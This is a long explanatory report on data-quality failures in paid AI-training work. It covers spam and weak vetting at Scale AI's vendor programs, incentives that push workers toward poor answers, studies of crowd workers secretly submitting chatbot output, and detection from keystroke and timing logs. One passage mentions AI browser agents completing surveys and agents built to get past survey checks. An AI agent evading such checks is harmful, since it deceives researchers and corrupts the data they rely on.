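When Kennedy and colleagues tested a location check in October 2018, they first warned people to turn off any masking service, so that Americans who used one for privacy could still take part. The check blocked 85 of the 406 people who tried to enter. It couldn't classify six others, whom the researchers let in and later traced to home connections in small Midwestern towns. One blocked worker complained of being an American abroad, which the researchers couldn't verify. Nobody used the formal appeal process, but this is weak evidence that the check made few mistakes, because a worker turned away from a short survey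 has little reason to appeal.

A document or video check at sign-up can't show who uses the account afterward. Repeating the face check helps if the owner has sold the account and disappeared, but an owner who gets half the pay has an incentive to appear on camera when asked and can pass the check.

Repeated checks also burden honest workers. Suppose a face check wrongly rejects one honest person in 200 and its mistakes are independent. After ten checks, about 5 percent of honest workers will have been rejected at least once. Outlier has more than 900,000 workers, so checking all of them once could wrongly reject about 4,500.

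European regulators now have to consider whether such checks are legal. On 27 October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria (*AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, 2026). One of its objections is that workers must submit to biometric verification to earn money. According to Reuters reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), workers send identity documents and face videos to a company called Persona, and noyb alleges that Outlier repeated these checks without explanation. Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them (Popular AI, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, 2026). By 3 November, no regulator had established wrongdoing.

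## Spam and failed oversight at large annotation vendors

A developer that buys labeled data through a vendor usually relies on the vendor to check workers' identities, test them with gold questions and do most of the reviewing. The vendor therefore decides which workers to admit and which answers are good enough to deliver. It has a reason to care about quality because bad data can lose it the customer, but checking also costs it money.

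Suppose the developer pays $10 per answer and the vendor pays workers $6. If a fifth of the answers are spam, and the vendor pays for them but throws them away, each good answer costs it $7.50 and its margin falls from $4 to $2.50. It can restore the $4 margin by delivering the spam or by refusing to pay for answers it rejects. Refusing to pay shifts the cost to workers, including those whose good work reviewers rejected by mistake.

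The developer can inspect a sample of the vendor's answers, but a small sample doesn't reveal much. If the vendor reports that 2 percent of answers are spam and the true figure is 5 percent, a random sample of 50 will contain at most one spam answer 28 percent of the time. Inspection also depends on the developer's staff recognizing spam. Gibberish is easy to spot, but a plausible wrong answer in organic chemistry is hard to spot without a chemist on staff.

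### The Bulba Experts program

Sam Blum's *Scale AI's Spam, Security Woes Plagued the Company While Serving Google*, published by Inc. in June 2025, drew on internal documents and interviews with former contractors. It covered Bulba Experts, a program in which Scale AI freelancers, who were supposed to be experts in the relevant fields, helped train Google's AI systems. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* relayed the findings for the technology site Futurism.

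The problems lasted from March 2023 to April 2024. Landymore calls this 11 months, but the dates are about 13 months apart. In the documents, "spam" meant "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". This definition groups honest errors and undisclosed chatbot use with spam in the narrower sense, so a count based on it would be hard to interpret.

Scale AI seems to have done little to vet its workers. A former queue manager, who reviewed and approved work on the company's Remotasks platform, told Inc. that there were no background checks and that nobody verified the degrees customers required for some projects. A former contributor said that many workers lacked the advanced degrees their work called for, and that the company "just hired everybody who could breathe." The queue manager also recalled that the team that assigned workers once "dumped 800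 spammers" into the manager's group, where they spammed every task.

Former contractors said that many spammers got paid because it was nearly impossible to catch them all. Some who were caught came back by using a VPN, which hides where a connection comes from. If spammers lose only the pay for each rejected item, spamming can pay better than honest work even when reviewers catch most of it. Suppose an honest worker spends an hour on a task that pays $15, while a spammer submits one every five minutes. Even if reviewers reject 80 percent of the spam, the spammer earns $36 an hour. In this example, honest work pays better only if reviewers reject more than about 92 percent of the spam.

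The countermeasures were crude. Supervisors were advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect ChatGPT's writing. Memos and guidelines called for rejecting or removing contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. In March 2024, Remotasks cut off workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan, according to a Rest of World report that Jon Gold summarized. Kenya and Pakistan were also named in the memos and guidelines, but this doesn't prove that spam was the reason for the cutoff. Like other location checks, a country ban also removes honest workers, and spammers can evade it with a VPN or a rented account.

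A Scale AI spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received anything. Landymore's article includes no response from Google.

### How much spam reached Google

Scale AI's reply is compatible with much of what the former contractors said, since a vendor can pay a spammer and still discard the work. If 30 percent of submissions are spam and reviewers never reject good work, catching nine out of ten spam answers leaves about 4 percent spam in the delivered data. Catching half leaves about 18 percent. The former contractors could see spam being submitted and paid for, but they may not have known how much the company later removed. The spokesperson didn't give a removal rate either.

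The figure of 800 spammers is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the group, since it would be 80 percent of 1,000 people but only 4 percent of 20,000. Memos about spam also tend to come from projects that have a lot of it. These memos are good evidence that managers knew about the problem and considered it serious enough to write policies, but they can't establish an overall defect rate. Estimating that rate would take a random sample of delivered answers, checked by people who don't work for the vendor. If 20 answers in a sample of 400 were bad, the true rate would probably be between 3 and 8 percent.

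A second set of documents became public because Scale AI had left them open to anyone with the link. Business Insider reviewed 85 Google Docs files, totaling thousands of pages, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. They included at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects. Other files contained ratings of individual workers and marked some as suspected cheaters.

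The worker ratings give some support to Scale AI's claim that it was looking for cheats. They don't show whether its suspicions were correct, and any worker wrongly listed as a cheater was exposed to anyone who found the link. The open manuals could also have made the checks easier to beat, because people who wanted to pass as competent could study what reviewers looked for. Some of the files were editable, so an outsider might have been able to change the instructions.

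The problems extended beyond Bulba Experts. A later Business Insider investigation, quoted in Briefly's *AI training is booming*, found internal documents showing that Scale AI had fought duplicate accounts, fraudulent accounts and VPN misuse for years. Like the earlier evidence, this shows that the problem was persistent but not how large it was.

### What the customers did

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI and hired its founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Several large customers then left or reduced their work with the company. These customers compete with Meta and had reason to worry about what it might learn from a supplier it half owned, so their decisions don't necessarily reflect the quality of Scale's data.

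Google was Scale AI's largest customer. Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025) cited five people familiar with the matter who said Google planned to leave after news of the deal broke. One of them said Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale AI that year. The period Inc. described had ended in April 2024, so Google apparently still meant to spend a great deal afterward. This suggests that the change of ownership, more than the spam, prompted the split. Google may still have been unhappy with the data, since a large customer may put up with a poor supplier until it finds another.

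OpenAI's reasons for leaving Scale AI had more to do with the product. According to *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025), a spokesperson said OpenAI had already been winding down its use of Scale AI before Meta bought its stake, having concluded over the previous six to 12 months that it needed more expertise than Scale AI could provide. By then, Scale AI supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data. But a few days before OpenAI confirmed the break, its chief financial officer had signaled that it would keep working with Scale AI, so the Meta deal may have hastened the split.

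Meta's experience is better evidence, because Meta had billions of dollars invested in Scale AI. *Cracks are forming in Meta's partnership with Scale AI*, a TechCrunch article republished by Villpress, reports that several sources said researchers in Meta's main superintelligence group considered Scale AI's data low quality and preferred to work with Surge AI and Mercor. A Meta spokesperson disputed that there were quality problems. Meta had also used both competitors before it created the group, so its work with them is by itself weak evidence of problems with Scale AI's data.

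The researchers may have been complaining that the data was too simple, rather than that it was spam. Even honest, carefully produced data can be too simple to improve an advanced model. Scale AI built its business on cheap crowdsourced labeling, which TechCrunch contrasts with competitors that began with highly paid experts. OpenAI's explanation is also consistent with this interpretation.

Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) reports that Scale AI took in just under $1 billion in 2025, up from $870 million the year before. But this revenue doesn't settle the matter, because the company's new chief executive, Jason Droege, had shifted investment away from labeling and toward helping companies and public agencies build their own AI applications.

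### Spammers, or the conditions of the work

Poor data may come from dishonest or unqualified workers, or from a vendor managing the work so badly that even capable people have trouble doing it well. Part of the Bulba record clearly fits the first explanation, because unclear instructions do not lead people to write gibberish. Returning through a VPN after a ban also looks dishonest, although a worker banned by mistake might do the same.

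Scale AI chose which workers to admit, assigned them to projects and paid them. If the former queue manager's account is right, customers asked for workers with degrees, but the company didn't verify those degrees and had too few people to track down spammers. Those would be management failures even if every spammer was dishonest, and unqualified workers may not have been dishonest.

If management explains the failures, it should affect honest, qualified people too, and many of them describe conditions that would make careful work difficult. For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, reporters interviewed more than 50 contractors for Outlier and its competitors. One of them, John, lived in Brighton and was about to begin a doctorate in literature. In three months he did about 36 hours of paid work at $15 an hour or less and 12 hours of unpaid training,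 which averages at most $11.25 an hour. He also spent two hours preparing for a project that never happened.

Unpaid training gives workers a reason to skim the guidelines, particularly when projects are short. If a project pays $15 an hour, a worker who studies the guidelines for four hours does $45 more in unpaid work than one who skims them in an hour.

| Paid work before the project ends | Average hourly pay, careful reader | Average hourly pay, skimmer |
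|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | $7.50 | $12.00 |
| 40 hours | $13.64 | $14.63 |

A worker who reads the guidelines carefully loses about a dollar an hour if the project provides 40 hours of work, but loses more per hour if it is suddenly cancelled. Workers can't know in advance whether that will happen. Ettinger reports in *AI firm fires 1,000 contractors—sparking fears of looming bubble burst* that Scale AI cut off more than 1,000 contractors at once in 2024, some of whom said they lost access while typing. The company attributed this to a "shift in business strategy" and said it was not a layoff because it affected only contractors on project-based work.

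Time limits create a similar problem. On some Outlier projects, workers who ran over the allotted time could continue at a lower rate, but earned nothing for the task if they hadn't finished when the extra time ran out. A teacher with a doctorate told AlgorithmWatch about spending two hours reworking a document after the system flagged two faults. The teacher fixed one but couldn't identify the other, and faced losing all the pay for the task. A worker in that position has an incentive to submit anything the software will accept, whether or not it improves the answer.

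Other workers may have had too little information to resolve unclear instructions. Outlier gave customers and projects code names such as Cabbage Patch and Jellyfish Rubrics, and a language specialist said workers were strictly forbidden to discuss who the customer might be. Secrecy protects the customer's plans, but workers who know what the data are for are more likely to guess correctly what a vague guideline means.

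The vendors have answered some of these complaints. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch without addressing its specific questions. Scale AI said in *Scale and Remotasks* (2023) that people often misunderstood the work on Remotasks and how it paid workers. In The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* (April 2026), contractors reported repeated, unpaid interviews with an AI to qualify for assignments. Lawsuits have also accused Scale AI of advertising one rate and paying another. A source at the company told The Guardian that rates changed only when workers chose to join different, lower-paid projects.

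### Similar complaints at other vendors

A rater at GlobalLogic, a vendor that employed people to rate answers from Google's Gemini, told The Guardian that six months into the job, the time allowed for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, sometimes more. Casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces the passage.

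Shorter time limits leave raters less time to check facts, because reading still takes just as long. A rater who reads 250 words a minute needs four minutes to read two 500-word responses. Cutting the limit from 30 minutes to 15 therefore reduces the time for checking facts and deciding on a rating from 26 minutes to 11. A rater who used to look up ten claims might now look up four and trust the rest, which would favor answers that sound right. The ten trainers The Guardian interviewed described increasingly tight deadlines and felt they were helping to put out an unsafe product, but neither their accounts nor this calculation measures how many ratings were wrong.

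Other reports raise doubts about whether the people a vendor recruits are the ones who do the work. The Pulitzer Center describes an investigation in which reporters analyzed thousands of job postings by Mindrift, a platform owned by the vendor Toloka. They concluded that Mindrift hired far more people than it had work for so that it would look big enough to win contracts with technology companies. In *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, on casilli.fr, the sociologist Antonio Casilli cites a year-long investigation by Africa Uncensored, which found that thousands of highly qualified "AI tutors" sat idle for months while others did the work for minimal pay. A developer that relied on the résumés in a vendor's sales pitch could easily misjudge the labor it was buying.

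Casilli mainly blames how Scale AI managed its workforce and sold it to investors, rather than annotation itself. The working conditions make this plausible, but the post goes well beyond its evidence. It calls the company a Ponzi scheme, and it claims that Meta discovered the data were substandard, based on the opinions of some Meta researchers. Meta denied that the data were substandard.

The dishonest-worker explanation also applies to other vendors. In September 2026, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* reported that several contractors helping to train OpenAI's models had lost their jobs after using AI tools. The dismissals don't show how common the practice was, or whether better pay or more time would have prevented it.

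### What would separate the explanations

In July 2025, Scale AI cut 200 employees, 14 percent of its staff, and ended work with 500 contractors. Droege wrote in a memo that the labeling business had grown too quickly, causing bureaucracy and "unhelpful confusion about the team's mission", according to *Scale AI cuts 200 employees on the heels of Meta investment* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. He also blamed changes in demand. He was explaining layoffs a year after the Bulba period, so the memo is only indirect evidence about why the program filled with spam.

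The workers' accounts agree on several points. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union-backed report on data workers in the United States, also covers unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training. But people with complaints are more likely to talk to reporters and unions, and the interviews were mostly about pay and treatment. The accounts show how bad conditions could lead to bad data, but they don't measure how much bad data resulted.

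Outsiders cannot always tell whether a suspended worker was a spammer. One Outlier worker in India told AlgorithmWatch they had spent roughly five hours a day for about three days comparing pairs of chatbot answers, earning $20 to $30. Outlier then suspended the account for an unspecified breach of policy and paid nothing. The company may have caught a spammer or refused to pay an honest person for about 15 hours of work. A developer could therefore learn very little from the number of suspensions about how often either happens.

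A vendor could test whether working conditions contribute to mistakes. It could randomly choose half the qualified workers on a new project, pay them for their training and give them twice as long per task, then compare both groups on the same hidden gold questions. If the better-treated group made far fewer mistakes, conditions were part of the problem. If both groups did equally badly, the vendor would have more reason to look at its recruiting. The developer would still need to choose the gold questions and see the raw scores, because otherwise it would again be relying on the vendor's account of its own work.

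## Contract workers who submit language-model output as their own

Scale AI's internal documents classified chatbot-written work as spam. Unlike gibberish, such work can be accurate, well organized and better than what the worker could have written alone.

Undisclosed model use means submitting a language model's output as one's own work where the rules forbid it. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, about collecting written answers from crowd workers. Of the 120 who gave a view on when workers may use a model, 14 said never. Another 61 would allow it in some situations, most often for polishing grammar, and 40 thought it fine in studies of how people use models.

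Some commercial rules are stricter. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained a document for contractors who review other contractors' work on OpenAI's models. It forbids them to use AI, even for translation or through the writing aid Grammarly. Many of the researchers would not have objected to a reviewer using software to correct punctuation.

Some requesters don't mention language models. Several of the studies below gave workers no instructions about them, so their figures measure how many workers used a model, not how many knowingly broke a rule.

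### The 2023 study on Mechanical Turk

The claim that up to 46 percent of Mechanical Turk workers used AI comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. Around 1 June 2023, they paid workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper from about 400 words to roughly 100, a task they expected to take about four minutes. After removing two duplicates, they had 46 summaries from 44 workers.

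The researchers trained a classifier to find the model-written summaries, using text about the same 16 abstracts. The human examples included 128 summaries from a 2019 study, before ChatGPT existed. ChatGPT wrote another 320 summaries from the instructions given to workers. The classifier did very well on examples it hadn't trained on, and it estimated the probability that each new summary was synthetic.

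The range of 33 to 46 percent comes from applying two cutoffs to those probabilities. Counting every summary above 50 percent gives 21 of the 46, and counting only those above 98 percent gives 15. The range leaves out the uncertainty from having so few summaries. With that included, the stricter count is compatible with 20 to 45 percent of workers, and the looser one with 31 to 61 percent.

The researchers also recorded keystrokes and pasting, which were not inputs to the classifier, and used them to check its results. Workers typed only five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five as human. This is weak evidence of its accuracy, because a classifier that wrongly flagged one human summary in five would still label all five correctly about a third of the time. Many workers pasted phrases from the abstract, so pasting alone did not show that they had used a model.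 Stronger evidence comes from 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the abstract. The classifier flagged ten of them, which suggests that the pasted text came from a model.

Besides the tiny sample, the study's main limitation is its task, which the researchers chose partly because it was laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. A worker could copy the whole job into ChatGPT, instructions included, and paste back the result. Workers couldn't do that with an image-labeling task in June 2023, because ChatGPT didn't accept images until that September.

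### Asking workers not to, and making it harder

In July 2023, the same group gave the summarizing task to workers on Prolific, the survey company's platform, without mentioning language models (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). They counted model use in three ways and got rates of 33 to 35 percent. The number of workers is 168 in the preprint and 161 in the version later published in *Communications of the ACM*. Two of the six authors worked for Prolific.

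Later that month the researchers randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task. Some workers got an indirect request to summarize "in your own words." Others got a direct request not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, with a notice that the researchers would be monitoring. Separately, the researchers showed some workers the abstract as an image, which they couldn't copy as text, and disabled copying and pasting for others. The table gives the classifier's estimate of model use in each version.

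| Request | No hurdle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Averaged across the other conditions, the image lowered model use by about 8 percentage points, disabling pasting by 7, and the direct request by 6. The indirect request lowered it by 2, which could easily be chance. Combining the direct request with either the image or disabled pasting cut estimated use from 27.6 percent to about 16 percent, a reduction of a little over two fifths.

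Workers also reported whether they had used ChatGPT. With no hurdle in place, the direct request cut admissions from 15.8 to 3.0 percent, while the classifier's estimate fell only from 27.6 to 24.0 percent. The request seems to have reduced admissions more than actual use, though the groups were small, with about 80 workers each. A stricter test flagged only the 31 workers who finished implausibly fast or pasted in leftovers from ChatGPT's web page. Of these, 11 admitted using a model.

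Measures that make it harder for workers to use a language model can also remove evidence that they used one. Veselovsky and colleagues pointed out that a requester who disables pasting can no longer look for pasted text. Showing text as an image to prevent copying became less effective once ChatGPT accepted images, because a worker could upload a screenshot.

People who admitted using a model finished about 22 percent faster. At the study's rate of £10 an hour, that speed was worth less than an extra £3 an hour. Saving effort may have mattered to them as much as saving time, in which case higher pay alone might not stop people from using models.

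### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Both studies cover the summer of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's launch. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, collected newer data in July and August 2025. They surveyed 250 people in the United States about privacy and drones, using multiple-choice and written questions. All participants had approval rates above 98 percent. The researchers flagged people who copied the survey's text and also pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted something for every written answer, or who admitted using a model.

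| Platform and version | People | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, 5 minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, 10 minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, 5 minutes, asked not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk, 5 minutes | 49 | 83.7% |

The gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance, even with groups of 50. The differences among the Prolific groups could be chance, because the counts were only four, one and zero people. A true rate of 3 percent or 19 percent could have produced the 8 percent figure.

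Differences between the two studies may explain why estimated model use on Prolific fell from a third to 8 percent in two years. Workers are more tempted to use a chatbot to summarize a medical abstract than to give an opinion about drones, and the two teams measured different things. Xu and Malkin also couldn't confirm who had used a model, and they would have missed someone who gave a chatbot screenshots and pasted only some of the answers. They list other researchers' estimates, which range from about 21 percent of participants in a focus-group study to 45 percent who copied or pasted in another study. The 45 percent is an upper limit, because people also paste for other reasons.

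These figures count people who used a model for at least part of their work, so they don't necessarily conflict with the Prolific-funded study that Retraction Watch covered. That study flagged fewer than 1 percent of responses from 12 companies, but it was designed to detect surveys that software had completed without a person.

Xu and Malkin tried disabling copy and paste for another 51 Mechanical Turk workers. At least 27.5 percent still seemed to use a model, and one answer to a simple question about a dinner guest was 72 words long. The survey recorded no keystrokes from 13.7 percent, possibly because they had switched off the code that blocked pasting. Of the 51 workers, 29.4 percent gave useless written answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy, and some of them may have switched from using chatbots to submitting spam.

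A request not to use AI had a clearer effect on AI agents than on people. In February 2026 the researchers told three commercial browser agents to fill in the survey, using several prompts. On the ordinary version, Anthropic's Claude finished 17 of 30 attempts and Perplexity's agent finished 21. When the survey asked for answers without AI help, Claude finished none and Perplexity's agent finished seven. Google's Gemini refused every version. The request protects a requester from a lazy worker with an off-the-shelf agent, but offers little protection against agents built to get past survey checks, like the ones Westwood and Zhang's team used.

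The survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, which ran until March 2026, shows how widely researchers have met the problem. Of 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen some that they believed came from a model. That is a share of researchers, and it would be high even if few workers used models. If only one worker in 50 did, a researcher who hired 100 people would have an 87 percent chance of getting at least one. (Nine of the 155 people who took the survey said they had used AI to fill in parts of it. The instructions hadn't told them not to.)

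Figures for paid AI training are harder to find. A contractor told Cox that "there are tons that have been caught" in a group of thousands, and OpenAI's vendors have dismissed people for submitting model output. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it confirms has done so. Neither the contractor nor Mercor gave a rate, and even a count of dismissals would omit workers who weren't caught.

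### What a buyer loses, and what it may gain

The strongest objections to model-written answers are that they resemble one another, teach a new model to imitate an existing one, and contain no independent human judgment. The developer also overpays, since it could get a chatbot's answers directly for much less than a worker's fee. This is a weaker objection because, if the answers are good, the wasted money may be the only harm.

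There is decent evidence that model-written answers resemble one another more than human-written ones do. In the Prolific experiments in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, summaries that the classifier marked as synthetic had a similarity score of 45.6 percent, against 27.1 percent for the rest. The classifier may account for part of that gap, since it was trained to recognize ChatGPT's style and will pick out texts that share a style. Xu and Malkin identified suspected model users mainly by whether they pasted text, and still found that these users gave answers closer to one another in meaning. Asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected users named a scientist or technologist, compared with one of the other 153 people. Six of the 16 named Alan Turing.

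Suspected model users' written answers about drones looked richer individually, with a median of four themes each, compared with one for other respondents. But they could mislead a requester about what people want. Among suspected model users, 11.1 percent wanted drone operators to delete their data, compared with 29.6 percent of other respondents.

Some of these differences may be between the platforms' workers, because 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the other 153 people came from Prolific. Suspected users were also more comfortable with drones filming them in private spaces such as bedrooms. Those answers could have come from a chatbot or from careless clicking. Careless clicking seems likely for some of them, because only 67 percent got an easy reading question right, compared with 91 percent of the others, and all three chatbots that the researchers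 tried answered it correctly.

The other two objections follow from what developers want the data for. Suppose a developer pays people to write better answers than its chatbot gives, and they paste in the chatbot's answers instead. The dataset contains no corrections, and the developer has paid to train the model on its own mistakes. If they paste answers from a competitor's better model, the developer's model may well improve, but it will also pick up the competitor's mistakes and habits.

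The best evidence on the other side comes from the Prolific experiments, where summaries classified as synthetic kept 40.1 percent of the key terms in the original abstract, compared with 31.2 percent for those classified as human. The 2019 study had found that this measure closely tracked people's judgments of a summary's quality. Asking workers directly not to use models lowered the share of key terms by 5.8 percent. The results were similar among summaries classified as human, so a ban can make work worse even when people obey it. The researchers suspect that the warning also made honest workers reluctant to reuse phrases from the abstract.

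But the 2019 study had collected those summaries to learn what people leave out when they pass information along. A summary that kept more of the key terms because a chatbot wrote it was worse data for that purpose, though a company that only wanted readable summaries of medical papers would have preferred it.

### Factual labels, preferences and expertise

The case for harm is weakest when a developer buys factual labels. Veselovsky and colleagues cite early studies in which language models labeled text more accurately than crowd workers, and one in which the models beat experts. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), developers of reward models, which score a chatbot's answers, compared ways of choosing the better of two answers. People working without models produced worse data than people working with them, especially on objective tasks such as math and code, where models could use tools to check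 the answer. The developers had arranged the models' help themselves, so they knew where each judgment came from.

A buyer who doesn't know that workers are pasting chatbot answers can lose out even if the chatbot is more accurate than the workers. If workers are right 80 percent of the time and a chatbot 90 percent, the majority answer of five independent workers is right 94 percent of the time, but if all five paste from the chatbot, their majority is right only 90 percent of the time. If the labels are an answer key for testing models, pasting also favors whichever model the workers used, much as GPT-4's suggestions inflated its score in Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara's experiment.

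Developers collect preference rankings to learn which of two replies people like better. A chatbot can only predict this, and it may predict badly for people whose views its output tends not to reflect. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* gives the example of climate change, on which earlier research had found models' opinions closer to those of liberal and wealthy people. If a fifth of the workers have a chatbot do their rankings, a minority view could be underrepresented in the data without any sign that something is missing.

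The usual reply is that the human rankings weren't very good to begin with. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people asked for their preferences often answer without holding any real opinion, or make one up on the spot from cues in the question. In two datasets of human feedback, removing annotators whose answers were highly inconsistent changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. One contractor admitted to Cox that they sometimes chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer.

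This weakens the harm argument but doesn't refute it. Random choices tend to cancel out over many workers, but a chatbot's preference doesn't, because it affects every pasted ranking. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the human inconsistency also leaned in particular directions, so it wouldn't all cancel out either. Still, a developer that sees vague or inconsistent human rankings has a reason to improve its questions. If a chatbot replaced some of the workers without the developer's knowledge, the data would look more consistent and the developer would be less likely to notice the problem.

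When experts are hired for their reasoning, the damage depends on which questions they give to a language model. Mercor told Cox that it hires experts for their "expertise and judgement." Suppose a developer's model already answers 70 of 100 legal questions correctly, and a lawyer is paid to answer all 100. Most of the value is in the lawyer's corrections to the other 30. If the lawyer pastes the same model's answers to 20 questions chosen at random, the developer loses about six of those corrections. But a busy lawyer is more likely to use the model for the questions that take longest. If those are also the ones the model gets wrong, the developer could lose 20 corrections even though the lawyer answered the other 80 questions honestly.

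A lawyer who asks a model for a draft and then checks every step may provide all 30 corrections, perhaps with fewer slips. Ten of the researchers who responded to Velutharambath and colleagues named this kind of checking as an acceptable use of models. But careful checking and a quick skim can produce the same text. A developer that permits drafts could ask for the model's draft along with the lawyer's changes, which would at least show what the lawyer added.

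### Evidence of damage to trained models

The studies of crowd workers measured their answers but didn't train a model on them. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* cites research by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, published in Nature in 2024, for the claim that generated data can degrade later models. That research supports a general worry about training on model output, but it doesn't show what happens when, say, a fifth of the answers in an otherwise human dataset come from a chatbot that may be better than the developer's own. Of the 127 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues what effects they expected, 12 mentioned the training of future systems, but these were opinions.

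*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that reward models improved when people and models chose the training data together under clear instructions. This suggests that model involvement needn't spoil a dataset when it is permitted and verified. It doesn't show that secretly pasting in unchecked model output is harmless.

A developer could measure the effect on its own product by randomly splitting qualified workers into two groups, giving both the same prompts, and training a copy of the model on each group's answers. One group would write under supervision, and the other would be free to paste from a chatbot. This would be better than comparing models trained with and without suspected answers, because workers who paste may also be careless or choose different questions. For preference data, the developer would need to test both copies against new judgments that it had watched people make. If a chatbot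 supplied those judgments, the copy trained on pasted answers could score higher just because it had learned the chatbot's preferences.

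## Detecting misconduct from how the work was done

When a finished answer doesn't reveal whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, a buyer can check process evidence. This means records of how the worker produced the answer, such as timing, keystrokes and pasting. Vendors also use software and human reviewers to infer from the text alone how someone wrote it. These methods can catch workers whose pasted answers would pass every gold question, but they can also lead to false accusations.

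| Evidence | What it can suggest | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Completion time | Nobody could have written the answer that fast | The worker drafted it before opening the form |
| Keystrokes and mouse movements | The worker never scrolled down to the material | A large screen showed everything at once |
| Paste events | The text came from outside the form | The worker wrote it in another program |
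| Screen recording | A chatbot was open during the job | The worker was using it for something else |
| Text classifier | The wording resembles a model's | The worker writes in a formal, formulaic way |
| Human reviewer | The answer seems unlike a person's work | The reviewer is wrong about how people write |

Completion time is the easiest of these to collect, but it can be misleading. Mechanical Turk started timing when a worker accepted a job, and many workers accepted several at once, so the recorded times included waiting. Slow work can also be suspicious. The workers with masked locations, for example, seemed to be taking longer because they were looking up answers about American politics.

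### Predicting quality from clicks and keystrokes

In *Instrumenting the Crowd* (2011), Rzeszotarski and Kittur proposed judging work from logs of workers' behavior, without looking at the answers. Their script recorded each click, keypress, scroll, mouse movement and switch away from the page, timed to the millisecond. In three experiments on Mechanical Turk, they trained programs to predict the quality of the work from these logs.

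In the first, workers earned five cents for ticking the nouns in a list of 40 words, a fairly high rate that the researchers chose to attract cheats. A submission passed if it classified at least 80 percent of the words correctly, a lenient threshold, since ticking nothing would score 73 percent on average. The program predicted passes and failures correctly for 83.2 percent of the 185 submissions, while always guessing "pass" would have been right for 63 percent. Some of its inputs nearly revealed the result, because a worker who clicks on very few boxes can't have found many nouns. Without those inputs, it was right 78.3 percent of the time, relying on scrolling, mouse movement and the gap between the time Mechanical Turk recorded and the time spent on the page.

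Those 185 submissions came from only 21 people, so the program may have learned the habits of individuals. When the researchers added each worker's identity to the program's inputs, the correlation between predicted and actual scores rose from 0.33 to 0.89. Identity is useful when the requester has scored a worker's earlier jobs, but it doesn't help with a newcomer.

In the second experiment, workers wrote keywords for four pictures, and two raters judged 17 of the 114 submissions to be clear cheating. A program that used only the total time and the number of different characters typed classified 93.0 percent of the submissions correctly. Accusing no one would have been right 85 percent of the time, so the program only reduced the number of mistakes from 17 to eight. The researchers had asked half the workers to pretend to be "clever cheaters", but many of them wrote acceptable keywords anyway,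 perhaps because cheating cleverly was harder than doing the job.

The third experiment was a reading test, in which quality was much harder to predict from the logs. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.26, compared with 0.59 for the rated quality of the keywords. People can think hard about a passage without touching the mouse. Many of those who did well had also pasted their written answer from the passage.

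A requester still has to score some work by hand before training such a program. In the keyword experiment, predictions became reliably better than chance once the program was trained on about 23 scored submissions, a fifth of the total. A program trained on the reading test also predicted scores on the noun task fairly well, with a correlation of 0.49, so a requester might be able to reuse a program for similar jobs. *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability*, by Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues, later proposed three models that use behavior to predict whether a label is correct and how accurate a worker is.

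Workers who cheated in 2011 mostly did as little as possible, and these programs learned to recognize that behavior. In *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2015), Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues showed how much bad work doesn't fit that description. They paid 1,000 workers 20 cents each to complete a survey about their earlier jobs, posted through the crowdsourcing company CrowdFlower. Of these workers, 432 failed at least one of two attention checks, and only 335 of the 568 who passed both gave perfect responses.

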